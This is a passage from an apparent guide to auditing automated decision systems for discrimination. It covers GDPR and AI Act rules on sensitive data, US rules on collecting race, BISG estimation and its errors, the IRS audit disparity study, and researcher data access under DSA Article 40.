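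If no law fits, researchers can still rely on explicit consent, with the problems described above. They can also use data that people have manifestly made public themselves, such as a politician's stated opinions. This rarely helps with outcome data, because loan applicants, for example, do not publish their ethnicity alongside the bank's decision.

Some typical combinations look like this:

| Audit | Operator's Article 6 ground | Auditor's Article 6 ground | Article 9 exception |
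|---|---|---|---|
| A public university compares women and men at a bank | Legitimate interest | Public task, if national law provides one | None needed |
| The same university compares ethnic groups | Legitimate interest | Public task | National research law, or explicit consent |
| A charity compares disabled and other claimants at a welfare agency | Public task | Legitimate interest | National research law, if it covers the charity and the agency, or explicit consent |
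| A newspaper compares ethnic groups at a private employer | Legitimate interest | Legitimate interest, unless a journalism exemption applies | Explicit consent, or a national exemption that also covers the employer's disclosure |

The newspaper is in the weakest position. Even if a journalism exemption allows it to analyse the records, the employer may have no exception that allows it to share them.

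### Safeguards, and who answers for them

Article 89 of the GDPR requires safeguards for all research, whichever legal ground the parties rely on. Researchers must use anonymous data if it can answer the question, and otherwise pseudonymised data if possible. The European Data Protection Board accepts directly identifying data only if it is strictly necessary. This order of preference is a reason to request totals before individual records.

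Large-scale processing of special category data also requires a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks and the measures against them. It should cover how much data the auditor will hold, whether that data will be combined with other files, how someone might re-identify people, and what publication could reveal. The EDPB wants it to cover harms beyond privacy too, such as discrimination and stigma. For example, a finding that group B defaults more often could hurt people in group B who were never in the file.

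The EDPB suggests many further safeguards, including independent oversight, secure environments, confidentiality duties and penalties for re-identifying people. Two of its suggestions need care in an audit. An unconditional right to object could skew the sample, as consent does. A promise that the results will not affect the participants makes sense for a survey panel, but an audit that finds 80 extra refusals might lead to reviews or compensation for the people refused, and the auditor should not promise to prevent this.

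If the operator and the auditor jointly decide the purposes and essential methods in the research protocol, they may become joint controllers, even if only the auditor handles the data. People in the records could then claim compensation from either. Merely agreeing to a finished protocol does not always make them joint controllers. If the auditor writes the protocol alone, responsibilities are clearer and the auditor has better evidence of independence.

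Sending personal data to a researcher outside the European Economic Area, or letting them view it remotely, requires a further legal basis. This is usually a Commission decision that the destination protects data adequately, or a set of standard contractual clauses. In April 2026 the EDPB approved a certificate, Europrivacy, that recipients abroad can obtain for this purpose. For a single audit, it may be simpler to have a European partner analyse the records and send only anonymous results.

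### Does the GDPR need an exception for detecting discrimination?

In *Using sensitive data to prevent discrimination by artificial intelligence* (2023), the legal scholars Marvin van Bekkum and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius asked whether the GDPR should have a new exception to allow such use. They argued that in many circumstances the existing ban prevents organisations from using special category data to find discrimination, and they set out the arguments for and against changing it.

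The argument for an exception is that a ban on processing ethnicity data can hide discrimination against the minorities it is meant to protect. An employer that suspects its screening software of rejecting applicants from one ethnic group cannot check without knowing the applicants' ethnicity. Applicants who want the job may not feel free to refuse consent, and research laws do not cover a routine internal check.

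Opponents can reply that new files on applicants' ethnicity or religion could be leaked or used for profiling. A company might also use bias testing as a pretext for collecting such data, and nothing guarantees that it will fix any bias it finds. Article 9(2)(g) already allows the EU or a member state to authorise such testing by law, so the GDPR may not need amending.

That last point is right about the text, but it doesn't help an auditor in a country whose parliament has passed no such law. The objection that other methods are good enough is now weaker, because the synthetic data that Zaccour and colleagues tested hid real gaps, and the bounds from joining separate datasets can be too wide to use.

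The risks of leaks and misuse depend heavily on who holds the data. An exception for every operator would create thousands of new files on ethnicity, far more than an exception for approved outside auditors working in a secure environment. The EDPB's guidelines describe a possible model, in which the law requires an education agency to make pupils' data available to approved research projects. The researchers work remotely on pseudonymised records, can download only aggregated results, and need ethical approval for health data. A similar law for lending or hiring records would answer much of the privacy objection and would also give access to outsiders, whom an exception for operators leaves out.

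The EU has so far made an exception for the companies and public bodies that build or use AI systems. The National Law Review reports that in January 2026 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor responded to a plan to widen it, recommending that processing under the exception be strictly necessary, clearly limited and subject to robust safeguards.

### From Article 10(5) to Article 4a of the AI Act

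The AI Act, adopted in 2024, distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems or market them under their own name, from deployers, which use them. Article 10(5) allowed providers of high-risk systems to process special category data to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include many tools for hiring, credit scoring and deciding on welfare benefits. A bank that bought a scoring model from another company was a deployer, so the article did not cover it.

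The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted Article 10(5) six days before it was due to apply and replaced it with a broader Article 4a. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It is separate from the Digital Omnibus that would amend the GDPR.

Article 4a covers providers and deployers of all AI systems, whether high-risk or not. The regulation's preamble calls detecting and correcting bias a substantial public interest, which ties the permission to Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR. The processing must be strictly necessary, and six conditions apply:

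- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, could not do the job effectively.
- Technical limits restrict reuse, and the organisation applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people with confidentiality duties have access, and the organisation controls and documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
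- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its processing records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

The fourth condition bars an operator that collects applicants' ethnicity under Article 4a from passing the rows to an outside auditor, such as a university, even if the operator wants to share them and has pseudonymised them. The condition does not apply to data that the operator holds lawfully under another exception, such as a national research law, so the auditor should ask which exception the operator used. Under the fifth condition, an auditor who arrives after the operator has corrected the bias may find that the data have been deleted.

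Anonymous totals are easier to share. The lender in the example could collect ethnicity under Article 4a, count the applications and refusals in each group, and publish those four numbers, which are not personal data if the groups are large enough. The lender needs the same numbers for its own bias test, so it would have no additional processing to justify, though a cautious lawyer might object that Article 4a covers only detecting and correcting bias, not preparing figures for outsiders. The auditor should ask for the totals before the deletion date.

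Article 4a does not compel most operators to test for bias either. It covers deployers and systems that are not high-risk, but expressly creates no obligation in those cases. Providers of high-risk systems have a duty to examine their data for bias, but the omnibus postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by then is exempt from the new requirements unless its design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. In December 2026, a lender may therefore test its model for ethnic bias under the AI Act, but the Act does not yet require anyone to do so.

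The amended Article 77 lets national authorities that enforce fundamental rights, including equality law, obtain information and documents created or kept under the AI Act. They do this through the market surveillance authority, the regulator that supervises AI systems, which can request the material from the provider or deployer if necessary. Researchers, journalists and charities have no such power, but they can take evidence of a disparity to an equality body that has it.

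## Finding the protected attribute when nobody recorded it

An auditor who has a legal ground for accessing the records, and an exception for the sensitive ones, may still find no column for race, ethnicity or disability. In Europe, the ban on processing special category data gives operators a reason not to collect this information. In the United States, some rules require operators to ask for it and others forbid them to.

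### American rules on asking

*Awareness in Practice* (Bogen, Rieke and Ahmed, 2019) compares credit, employment and healthcare. Credit has both extremes, with some lenders required to record protected attributes and others generally barred from doing so. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires mortgage lenders to record each applicant's race, ethnicity and sex, along with the loan amount and any reason for refusal. If an applicant declines to answer, the lender may guess from appearance and surname. The public can get a version of these records without identifying information, so an auditor of mortgage lending can often get data that already includes race.

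Most other consumer loans come under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. Regulation B, which implements it, largely bars lenders from collecting the same data, because regulators feared that lenders who knew an applicant's race would discriminate. The Federal Reserve twice considered allowing voluntary collection. Supporters said collection had not led to discrimination in mortgage lending, but banks objected to the cost, and in 2003 the Fed kept the ban. A lender may still collect the data to test itself for discrimination. The results are mostly privileged, though, so even government investigators usually can't get them.

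Lenders now have less reason to run such a test. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has removed "disparate impact" from Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. Disparate impact is discrimination through a rule that looks neutral but falls harder on one group, and comparing outcomes tends to reveal it. The law firm notes that courts may not accept the bureau's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The consumer-law organisation NCLC contends in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that the change contradicts 50 years of legal authority.

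A 2023 rule was due to make small-business loans an exception to the collection ban by requiring lenders that make at least 100 such loans a year to report detailed race and ethnicity data. The CFPB has since narrowed the rule, and lenders need not comply until 1 January 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements*.

Employers routinely collected demographic data when Bogen and colleagues wrote. Private employers with at least 100 staff reported workforce totals by race and sex each year, but those totals cover only people who were hired, and an auditor of hiring software also needs data on applicants who were turned down. Federal contractors had to ask applicants for this information too, under a 1965 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Data on disability is harder to get because the Americans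 with Disabilities Act generally bars employers from asking about it before they make a job offer.

Lawyers concluded that health insurers may record race, which insurers had at first believed was illegal. Many insurers and hospitals now collect it, without being required to, to find gaps in care. Most patients don't volunteer the information, so insurers often estimate it. Job boards, rental sites and social networks have no clear rule on whether they may collect such data, and Bogen and colleagues think the easiest course for them is to collect nothing that might reveal an awkward disparity.

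### The Privacy Act and federal agencies

The American government has a similar problem. *The Privacy-Bias Tradeoff* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes its practice since the Privacy Act of 1974 as a large experiment in data minimisation. The Act lets agencies collect only personal information that is relevant and necessary to their purposes, and restricts sharing between agencies without the person's written consent. Exceptions include statistical research and "routine use" compatible with the original purpose, but none mentions testing for bias. The Paperwork Reduction Act also typically requires an agency to get approval from the White House budget office and hold a round of public comment before adding a question to a form.

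Gupta and colleagues found that none of the ten large agencies they examined systematically collected demographic data linked to programme performance. In one disaster-grant programme, only successful applicants gave their details, so nobody could compare them with the applicants who were refused. Until at least 2021, the food stamp programme relied on officials guessing an applicant's race by sight. In January 2021, President Biden ordered agencies to assess their programmes for racial equity. Of the 25 agencies that filed plans, 21 named missing demographic data as an obstacle. Thirteen offered at most a partial or generic remedy.

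The statutes are only part of the explanation. In a survey of 79 federal respondents, 47 named laws against data sharing as a barrier to linking records, but 66 named other regulations and policies, which agencies can often change without Congress. Some agencies and companies also resisted because they feared the data would reveal bias.

Gupta and colleagues are less persuasive on public opinion. They found almost no privacy objections to equity assessments in 531 responses to a government consultation, but people who answer a consultation about racial equity are hardly representative of the public.

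### Asking, linking and estimating

Their comparison of the ways to fill the gap can be condensed as follows:

| Method | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Optional question | People describe themselves and can decline | Those who answer may differ from those who don't |
| Compulsory question | Everyone who applies answers | Some people may not apply |
| Separate sample survey | Fewer people have to answer | Expensive, especially for small groups |
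| Link to another body's records | Nobody has to answer a new question | Legal limits on sharing, and matching errors |
| Estimate from name and address | Covers nearly everyone cheaply | Errors that can bias the measured gap |

Linking records from two sources can work well for a body with enough authority to obtain both. In 2007 the Federal Reserve, at the direction of Congress, combined credit records with race data from the Social Security Administration to study credit scores. An outside auditor would have to persuade both record holders to share their data.

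Estimating the attribute needs much less cooperation than asking people or linking records, which explains its popularity, but it only suits attributes that names and addresses help to predict. Disability is not one of these, so an auditor studying it has to ask people or link records, and a link to a register of benefit claimants would miss disabled people who don't claim.

### Estimating race from a surname and an address

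The standard American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which health insurers and regulators have used for years and LinkedIn has applied to its American members. It gives each person a probability of belonging to each group. Bayes' rule supplies the formula:

P(B | surname, district) = P(B) × P(surname | B) × P(district | B) ÷ the sum of the same product for every group

In the running example, group B makes up 2,000 of the 10,000 applicants. Of these, 1,700 live in District 2, as do 2,300 of the 8,000 applicants in group A. Suppose an applicant from District 2 has a surname shared by 0.6% of group B and 0.2% of group A.

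| Step | Group B | Group A | Probability of group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants | 0.20 | 0.80 | 20% |
| Multiply by the share with this surname | 0.20 × 0.006 = 0.0012 | 0.80 × 0.002 = 0.0016 | 43% |
| Multiply by the share living in District 2 | 0.0012 × 0.85 = 0.00102 | 0.0016 × 0.2875 = 0.00046 | 69% |

Each percentage is the group B figure divided by the sum of the two groups' figures. An applicant with the same surname in District 1 would have a 14% probability of belonging to group B. In practice, analysts use much smaller areas, typically census block groups of 600 to 3,000 people.

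The last step assumes that surname and district are unrelated within each group, which is often false. Families from the same region may share both surnames and neighbourhoods, so the method can count the same evidence twice. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) accept that the assumption probably fails in practice, but cite earlier work in which the method performed well anyway. Their version adds first names, which identify Black Americans better than surnames do. The table of first names by race comes from mortgage applications and exists only because the law required lenders to ask about race.

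### How errors in the estimate change the gap

Suppose an auditor turns the probabilities into labels, which correctly identify 80% of group B and mislabel 5% of group A as group B. Suppose also that the labeling errors are unrelated to refusals, so the system refused 14% of group B and 10% of group A whether or not the label was right.

| | Labelled B | Labelled A |
|---|---|---|
| Actual members of group B | 1,600, of whom 224 refused | 400, of whom 56 refused |
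| Actual members of group A | 400, of whom 40 refused | 7,600, of whom 760 refused |
| Total | 2,000, of whom 264 refused | 8,000, of whom 816 refused |
| Refusal rate | 13.2% | 10.2% |

The measured gap is 3 points instead of the true 4 because each labelled group includes some members of the other. Actual members of group B make up 80% of those labelled B and 5% of those labelled A, a difference of 0.75. The auditor can recover the true gap by dividing the measured gap by that difference, since 3 ÷ 0.75 = 4.

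The correction works only if BISG's errors are unrelated to the outcome, and there are good reasons to doubt that. BISG classifies people most accurately when they have distinctive names and live in segregated districts. If those people are also poorer, a lender may refuse them more often than other members of their group. The errors are then related to the outcome, and researchers can no longer infer the size or even the direction of the bias from the accuracy figures.

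Elzayn and colleagues deal with this by calculating the gap in two ways. Their probabilistic estimator divides each person between the groups, so someone with an 80% probability counts as 0.8 of a person in group B and 0.2 in group A. Their linear estimator fits a straight line to the outcomes and reads off the difference between a probability of zero and a probability of one. They prove that in large samples:

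probabilistic estimate = true gap − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

linear estimate = true gap + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b)

Y is the decision, B is actual membership of the group, and b is the estimated probability of membership. The first covariance is positive if actual members are refused more often than non-members with the same estimated probability. The second is positive if, within each actual group, people with higher estimated probabilities are refused more often. When both are positive, the true gap lies between the two estimates.

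The example below shows what happens when they are not. In every row, the true gap is 4 points and the labels are 80% and 5% accurate, as before. The rows differ only in how often the labels are correct for the members of group B whom the system refused.

| Refused members of B with the right label | Gap between labels | Probabilistic estimate | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (no relation to refusals) | 3.00 | 2.25 | 4.00 |
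| 90% | 4.75 | 3.56 | 6.33 |
| 60% | −0.50 | −0.38 | −0.67 |

In the last row, all three figures show group A doing slightly worse. An auditor who saw only the labels would have no warning of the problem. To detect it, the auditor needs a set of people whose race is known, in order to check the sign of each covariance and whether the probabilities are accurate. A few thousand volunteers or a public register might be enough, if the people in that set resemble the rest of the people in the data.

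### Tax audits by race: getting the records

Elzayn and colleagues used this method to study how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) chooses which tax returns to audit. The IRS doesn't record taxpayers' race, and it keeps tax returns and the details of its selection process confidential.

In response to President Biden's 2021 order, Treasury economists worked with Stanford's RegLab, whose researchers could then analyse anonymised data on 148 million tax returns for 2014 and about 780,000 audits (Stanford HAI, 2023). One of the eight authors worked at the IRS and another at the Treasury. Treasury economists carried out the steps that required names and addresses, and passed only anonymised results to the rest of the team. The Treasury also checked the findings for confidential information before publication.

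The arrangement protected taxpayers well, but it depended on an agency willing to cooperate. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so an auditor could not cite it today to demand the same arrangement.

The researchers had first name, surname and location for 73% of returns and used whatever was available for the others. Their average estimated probability of being Black was 12.2%, the same as the Black population share in census figures. To check for related errors, a walled-off team matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which contain self-reported race. Both covariances were positive for taxpayers overall, so the two estimates could serve as lower and upper bounds. Matches in six other states gave similar results.

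### What the tax study found

The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The gap was 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points, against an overall audit rate of about 0.5%. An existing method reports every gap consistent with the known totals, as does the joining of separate datasets described earlier. That method could not establish which group faced more audits. The extra assumptions, and the voter records that support them, made the narrower range possible.

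Most of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers that depends on income and children. Black taxpayers were more likely to claim it, and claimants of any race were audited more often. But claimants also differed by race in how often they were audited, with a gap of about 2 to 2.9 points, compared with 0.10 to 0.18 points among non-claimants. The researchers could not confirm that the higher figure for non-claimants was a true upper limit.

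The selection system did not use race, and differences in underreporting did not fully explain the disparity, because the IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts. To find the cause, the researchers needed to know the correct tax for people whom the IRS had not selected. Auditors of lending or hiring rarely have true outcomes like these, but the IRS collects them by thoroughly checking a random sample of returns each year. Using nearly 72,000 of these checks from 2010 to 2014, the researchers simulated other ways of choosing which EITC claimants to audit, keeping the total number of tax audits the same.

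| Selection rule | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest overclaims of credits, known in advance | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest total underreporting, known in advance | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Largest predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |

The racial gap in audits depends heavily on what the IRS tries to find. When it looks for wrongly claimed credits, it mostly finds returns that list a child who doesn't qualify. This error is more common among Black claimants, partly because an unmarried partner generally cannot claim the other partner's child. When the IRS looks for all unpaid tax, it mostly finds people hiding business income, and the largest cases disproportionately involve taxpayers who are not Black.

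The selection process is secret, so these simulations only approximate it. But the simulated search for predicted credit overclaims produced rates close to the real ones, and public documents describe the main selection programme as a search for ineligible credit claims. I find no equally good alternative explanation in the study's evidence.

Changing the target would increase costs. The IRS spends about $370 to audit an EITC return with substantial business income, compared with $23 for other EITC returns, so the same staff could audit far fewer returns with business income.

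Missing data also contributed. The IRS uses birth records to confirm that a child belongs to the claimant. Those records more often lack the father's details when he is Black or Hispanic, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA). Uneven record-keeping also created a gap in Zaccour and colleagues' simulations.

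### The agency's response

In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that initial internal findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers may face more audits than their share of the population would predict. That September the IRS (2023) wrote that its work with the Treasury had validated the study's general findings. It promised substantially fewer audits by mail of the Earned Income Tax Credit and similar credits.

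The IRS division responsible for EITC audits began 183,607 of them in fiscal year 2023 and 86,521 in 2024, a fall of 53%. Halving the number of audits roughly halves the percentage-point gap in audit rates between Black and other claimants, but it leaves the ratio of those rates unchanged unless the selection changes too. The IRS did introduce a new scoring model and develop two machine-learning pilots, one aimed at business expenses, as the study had suggested.

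It is less clear whether any of this worked. *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the IRS's regular reviews of its selection system did not consider unintended bias. A year later, TIGTA found that the IRS still had no measurable goal for reducing the racial gap. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of the taxpayers it selects every year, using the same kind of name-and-address estimates that the researchers used.

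Staff cuts then changed the whole audit programme. According to CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35 percent in FY 2025*, new audits of individual returns dropped by 30% in a year, and the examinations and collections workforce shrank from 27,217 to 17,517. Hood (2026), in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest*, reports that middle-income earners remain the least likely to be audited. Figures by income don't show whether the racial gap has narrowed. Finding out would require repeating the race estimates on newer returns.

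### Objections to collecting or estimating race

Estimates misclassify people, and this matters most when money or treatment depends on the label. In 2013 regulators found that the car lender Ally Financial had overcharged more than 230,000 minority borrowers. They had no record of borrowers' race, so the CFPB used BISG to decide who should receive compensation, and some cheques went to white customers. The usual response is to use estimates only for group statistics. The District 2 applicant with a 69% probability would get the wrong label almost one time in three, but the same probability can contribute to a useful average. However, group statistics don't identify the people owed compensation. A regulator could use the estimates to decide whom to contact, then ask those people to confirm their race.

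The racial categories are crude. Elzayn and colleagues counted Hispanic and multiracial taxpayers as non-Black, so their main comparison cannot show whether the IRS treats Hispanic taxpayers differently from white ones. Some critics in healthcare object to sorting patients by race at all, arguing that it reinforces a social invention. But without racial categories, an auditor cannot measure the harm done to people whom others already treat according to race.

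Regulators banned the collection of protected attributes in consumer credit because they feared misuse. Mortgage lending offers some reassurance, since loans to minority communities rose after lenders began recording race, though Bogen and colleagues caution that the increase may already have been under way. They suggest storing race data separately and making enforceable commitments to use them only against discrimination. As IRS commissioner, Werfel gave a similar assurance in a letter, writing that the agency would never use race estimates to choose individuals for a tax audit. His letter does not bind his successors, however, so a statute would protect taxpayers better.

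Consent is the hardest objection to answer, because estimation classifies people without asking them. The 148 million taxpayers had no chance to refuse. Better accuracy doesn't address the concern of someone who objects to being classified, and keeping names from the researchers reduces the risk but doesn't mean that people consented. Asking people respects their choice, but those who decline can distort the result, as the earlier example of consent among refused applicants showed.

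The American tax authorities have not resolved whether to ask taxpayers their race. The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) urged the IRS to collect race data so that it could measure disparities directly. According to Gupta and colleagues, Treasury officials worry that a compulsory question would make people less willing to file their taxes.

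## Applying for platform data under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The tax study was possible because the Treasury chose to cooperate. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), by contrast, obliges the largest online platforms to give researchers data for certain kinds of study. The duty covers only platforms and search engines that have over 45 million monthly EU users and that the European Commission has designated. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists LinkedIn, TikTok, Temu, Zalando and Booking.com among them.

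### Public and non-public data

Article 40 contains two separate rights, and applicants who confuse them can lose months. Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025), a guide from the Irish media regulator, describes both:

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | What the service already shows publicly, such as public posts | Anything else the platform holds, if the study needs it |
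| Who can apply | Researchers without commercial interests, including those outside research organisations | Researchers at universities and other research organisations, including some charities |
| Where to apply | The platform | A national authority, called a Digital Services Coordinator |
| Who decides | The platform | The coordinator in the country where the platform has its main EU establishment |

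A charity can use the second right if it carries out scientific research to support its public interest mission. A journalist with no such affiliation can use only the first.

Under both rights, the research must help to detect, identify or understand systemic risks in the EU, which Article 34 of the DSA lists. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain that these include negative effects on fundamental rights, such as the right to non-discrimination. A study of whether a platform treats groups differently therefore qualifies if the difference could come from how the service works or how people use it. One employer's biased advert would be a weak basis for an application compared with a pattern across thousands of adverts. Researchers can also use Article 40(4) to test whether a platform's measures against a known risk are effective.

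### Planning a study of job adverts

Suppose researchers at a Dutch university want to know whether a job platform shows adverts unequally to women and men. The platform is a designated service with its main EU establishment in Ireland. With the same figures as in the lending example, 10,000 users match an employer's criteria, 8,000 men and 2,000 women. The platform never shows the advert to 10% of the men and 14% of the women.

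According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, applicants must first consider whether public data would be enough. Public data would not be enough here, because the researchers need data on the 14% of eligible users who didn't see the advert as well as the 86% who did. Designated services have to publish a repository of adverts, but its record of adverts and their audiences doesn't show which eligible users missed them.

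The researchers then have to find out what data the platform holds. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) requires each designated service to publish a catalogue that describes the data available to researchers, how the platform structures them, and how it suggests giving access. Catalogues should in particular include data on the risks that the platform identified in its annual risk assessment. If that assessment mentions discrimination in advertising, the researchers can quote it in their application. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a free library that lets an AI assistant search these assessments and cite the page.

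The catalogues may not help much. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports a September talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, who found them underdeveloped and highly superficial. But researchers may also ask for data that a catalogue omits. The delegated regulation's examples include each user's exposure to content, data on advert targeting, advertising prices and the results of tests on new features. The study needs the exposure and targeting data. Prices could help explain a gap, because an advert may reach fewer women if other advertisers are paying more to reach them.

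Gender is also easier to study here than ethnicity. The DSA bars platforms from showing adverts based on profiling with special category data, such as ethnicity, so a job platform has less reason to hold that data. A platform can object to a request if the data do not exist.

### What counts as "data"

Neither the DSA nor the delegated regulation defines "data". Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that this helps platforms, which tend to narrow the word to predefined sets of aggregated, anonymised figures. For an outcome audit, predefined categories are a greater problem than aggregation or anonymisation, because the platform's choice of categories can hide a gap like the one in Barcelona's mid-salary vacancies.

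Coimisiún na Meán tells applicants that they may request any type of data if they meet the conditions, and the delegated regulation's examples clearly include records about individual users. But those examples are in the preamble, which guides interpretation and creates no duty of its own, so a platform could still dispute whether a particular item is covered.

Researchers also have to describe data they have never seen. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) points out that a researcher who is refused broad access on privacy grounds may not know enough to make a narrower request. It proposes a minimum list of data that platforms must provide. Such a list would also help with disparity studies if it included who was eligible to see an advert, who saw it, and the attributes the platform already used for targeting.

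### Choosing the columns

The calculation from the lending example also applies here, so the researchers need data on about 1,030 women and 1,030 men. One randomly chosen advert per person is enough, and more adverts would reveal more about each user.

Each row might contain gender, whether the platform showed the advert, one of five job categories, and one of four bands of time spent on the platform. Time on the platform matters because people who rarely log in see fewer adverts. These four columns allow 2 × 2 × 5 × 4 = 80 combinations, with an average of about 26 people in each. Adding the user's country would multiply the combinations by 27, to 2,160, more than the number of people in the sample. The researchers should therefore leave the country out unless their question depends on it.

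Researchers also need each employer's targeting settings. Without them, they couldn't tell an advert that the employer aimed at men from one that the platform's own system delivered mostly to men. The platform can account for the settings itself by sampling only users who matched them.

In this case, the better choice is probably a single application for a small set of rows, with an explanation of why totals would not separate the effect of gender from that of time online. Asking for totals first and rows later would be less intrusive, and an auditor should do so with a willing operator. Under Article 40, however, each request needs its own application, which can take 80 working days. A platform asked for totals might also answer that it has never compiled them, whereas the rows certainly exist. The delegated regulation allows for the possibility that data may not exist, but has no provision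 requiring a platform to produce a new table.

### Showing that the team qualifies

An early rejection shows how strictly the authorities read applications. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe their request for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team had two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities, and two of the three had taken part in a pilot project on Article 40. Their application still failed five of the seven conditions.

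| Condition | What the advert study could submit | Result for the TikTok team |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation with a research organisation | Proof of employment, in English or Irish | Failed, because the documents were in another language |
| Independence from commercial interests | A declaration about this project, with supporting detail | Failed for lack of detail |
| Disclosure of funding | Each funder, amount and duration, including pending grants | Not among the failures |
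| Security, confidentiality and data protection | An impact assessment, security measures and a proposed means of access | Failed |
| Need for the data and the period requested | The sample-size calculation and a reason for each column | Failed |
| A systemic risk as the subject | Non-discrimination, and the platform's own risk assessment | Not among the failures |
| Free publication of the results | A list of the totals to be published and a minimum group size | Failed to reconcile publication with data protection |

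Most of the team's failures concerned evidence and paperwork, and none concerned the risk it wanted to study. That is encouraging for a disparity study, since the list of risks expressly includes non-discrimination. But most researchers lack the skills to prepare paperwork of this standard. Goanta and Iamnitchi concluded that an application is a legal procedure and has to come from an institution as much as from a researcher. They recommend involving the university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. If two universities apply together, they also need to agree who is liable for a leak.

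Three of the conditions concern personal data directly. To meet the fourth condition in the table, researchers must state their legal ground under the GDPR, normally public task or legitimate interest. If they want special category data, they are expected under the delegated regulation to rely on the exceptions for substantial public interest or research. The regulation does not mention explicit consent, the usual fallback elsewhere.

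A data protection impact assessment is required if the processing is likely to create a high risk for the people concerned. Coimisiún na Meán considers it good practice to do an assessment even when it is unclear whether one is needed. For the advert study, the assessment should cover the harm to a user if their current employer learned of the job search. The accompanying data management plan should set out where the team will keep the records, who can open them, and when the team will delete them. The German Center for User Rights' *Online tool for data protection concepts* helps applicants produce the security documents, including a risk assessment where one is necessary.

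The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025), revised in September 2026, offer limited help here. They have sections on advertising, recommender systems and risk assessments, but none on Article 40.

### From the portal to the request

The researchers submit a separate application for each platform through the Commission's online data access portal. They can apply directly to Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, or to the Dutch coordinator, which makes an initial assessment and forwards the application to Ireland. Because of its workload, Coimisiún na Meán encourages EU researchers to apply through the coordinator in their own country. It was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services in September 2025, according to its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).

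The same regulator decides whichever route the applicant chooses. Goanta and Iamnitchi applied in the Netherlands and so expected Dutch administrative law to protect them, but the Dutch assessment was only an opinion, and Irish law governed the decision. Under the Law Reform Commission's published version of the Irish *Broadcasting Act 2009*, the regulator can demand further information in writing before it decides, and the applicant must supply it within the stated period.

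The coordinator has 80 working days from submission, or about 16 weeks, to approve or reject the application, so one submitted in early December 2026 should get an answer around the start of April 2027. The coordinator can take longer if it explains the delay and gives a new date. During this time it may consult data protection authorities and independent experts. Researchers outside the EU can also apply, but sending them personal data requires extra checks, which can cause delay.

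If the coordinator approves the application, it gives the researchers vetted status for this project and sends the platform a "reasoned request" specifying what the platform must provide, how, by what date, and when access ends. The coordinator publishes an overview of the request on the portal, so later applicants can see which applications succeeded.

Researchers should carefully choose the access dates and the people named in the application, because there is no ordinary procedure for changing either afterwards. A team needs a new application to add a doctoral student or get more time. Journal reviewers often ask for more analysis months after a paper is finished, so the access period should allow for that. The team has to justify a longer period, because it also means keeping personal data longer.

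### Transfer or secure environment

The coordinator decides how the researchers will get the data. The platform may send a file through an interface or an encrypted transfer, or it may keep the records in a secure environment where the researchers can analyse but not remove them. The platform or an outside company can run that environment.

The team has a good case for a transfer of the 2,060 short rows above. Its case would be weaker if it wanted each user's full advert history, because a list of jobs that someone viewed over three months could reveal an illness, a pregnancy or a plan to leave an employer. A secure environment would then be the safer proposal. Even when requesting a transfer, the team could suggest a secure environment as a second choice, so that a coordinator worried about the transfer has an alternative to rejection.

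The operator of the environment must log what researchers do there, so a platform that runs it could follow an audit of itself before publication. Researchers concerned about this can propose an outside operator. Any operator must show the coordinator that researchers will have enough computing power and access only to the data in the request.

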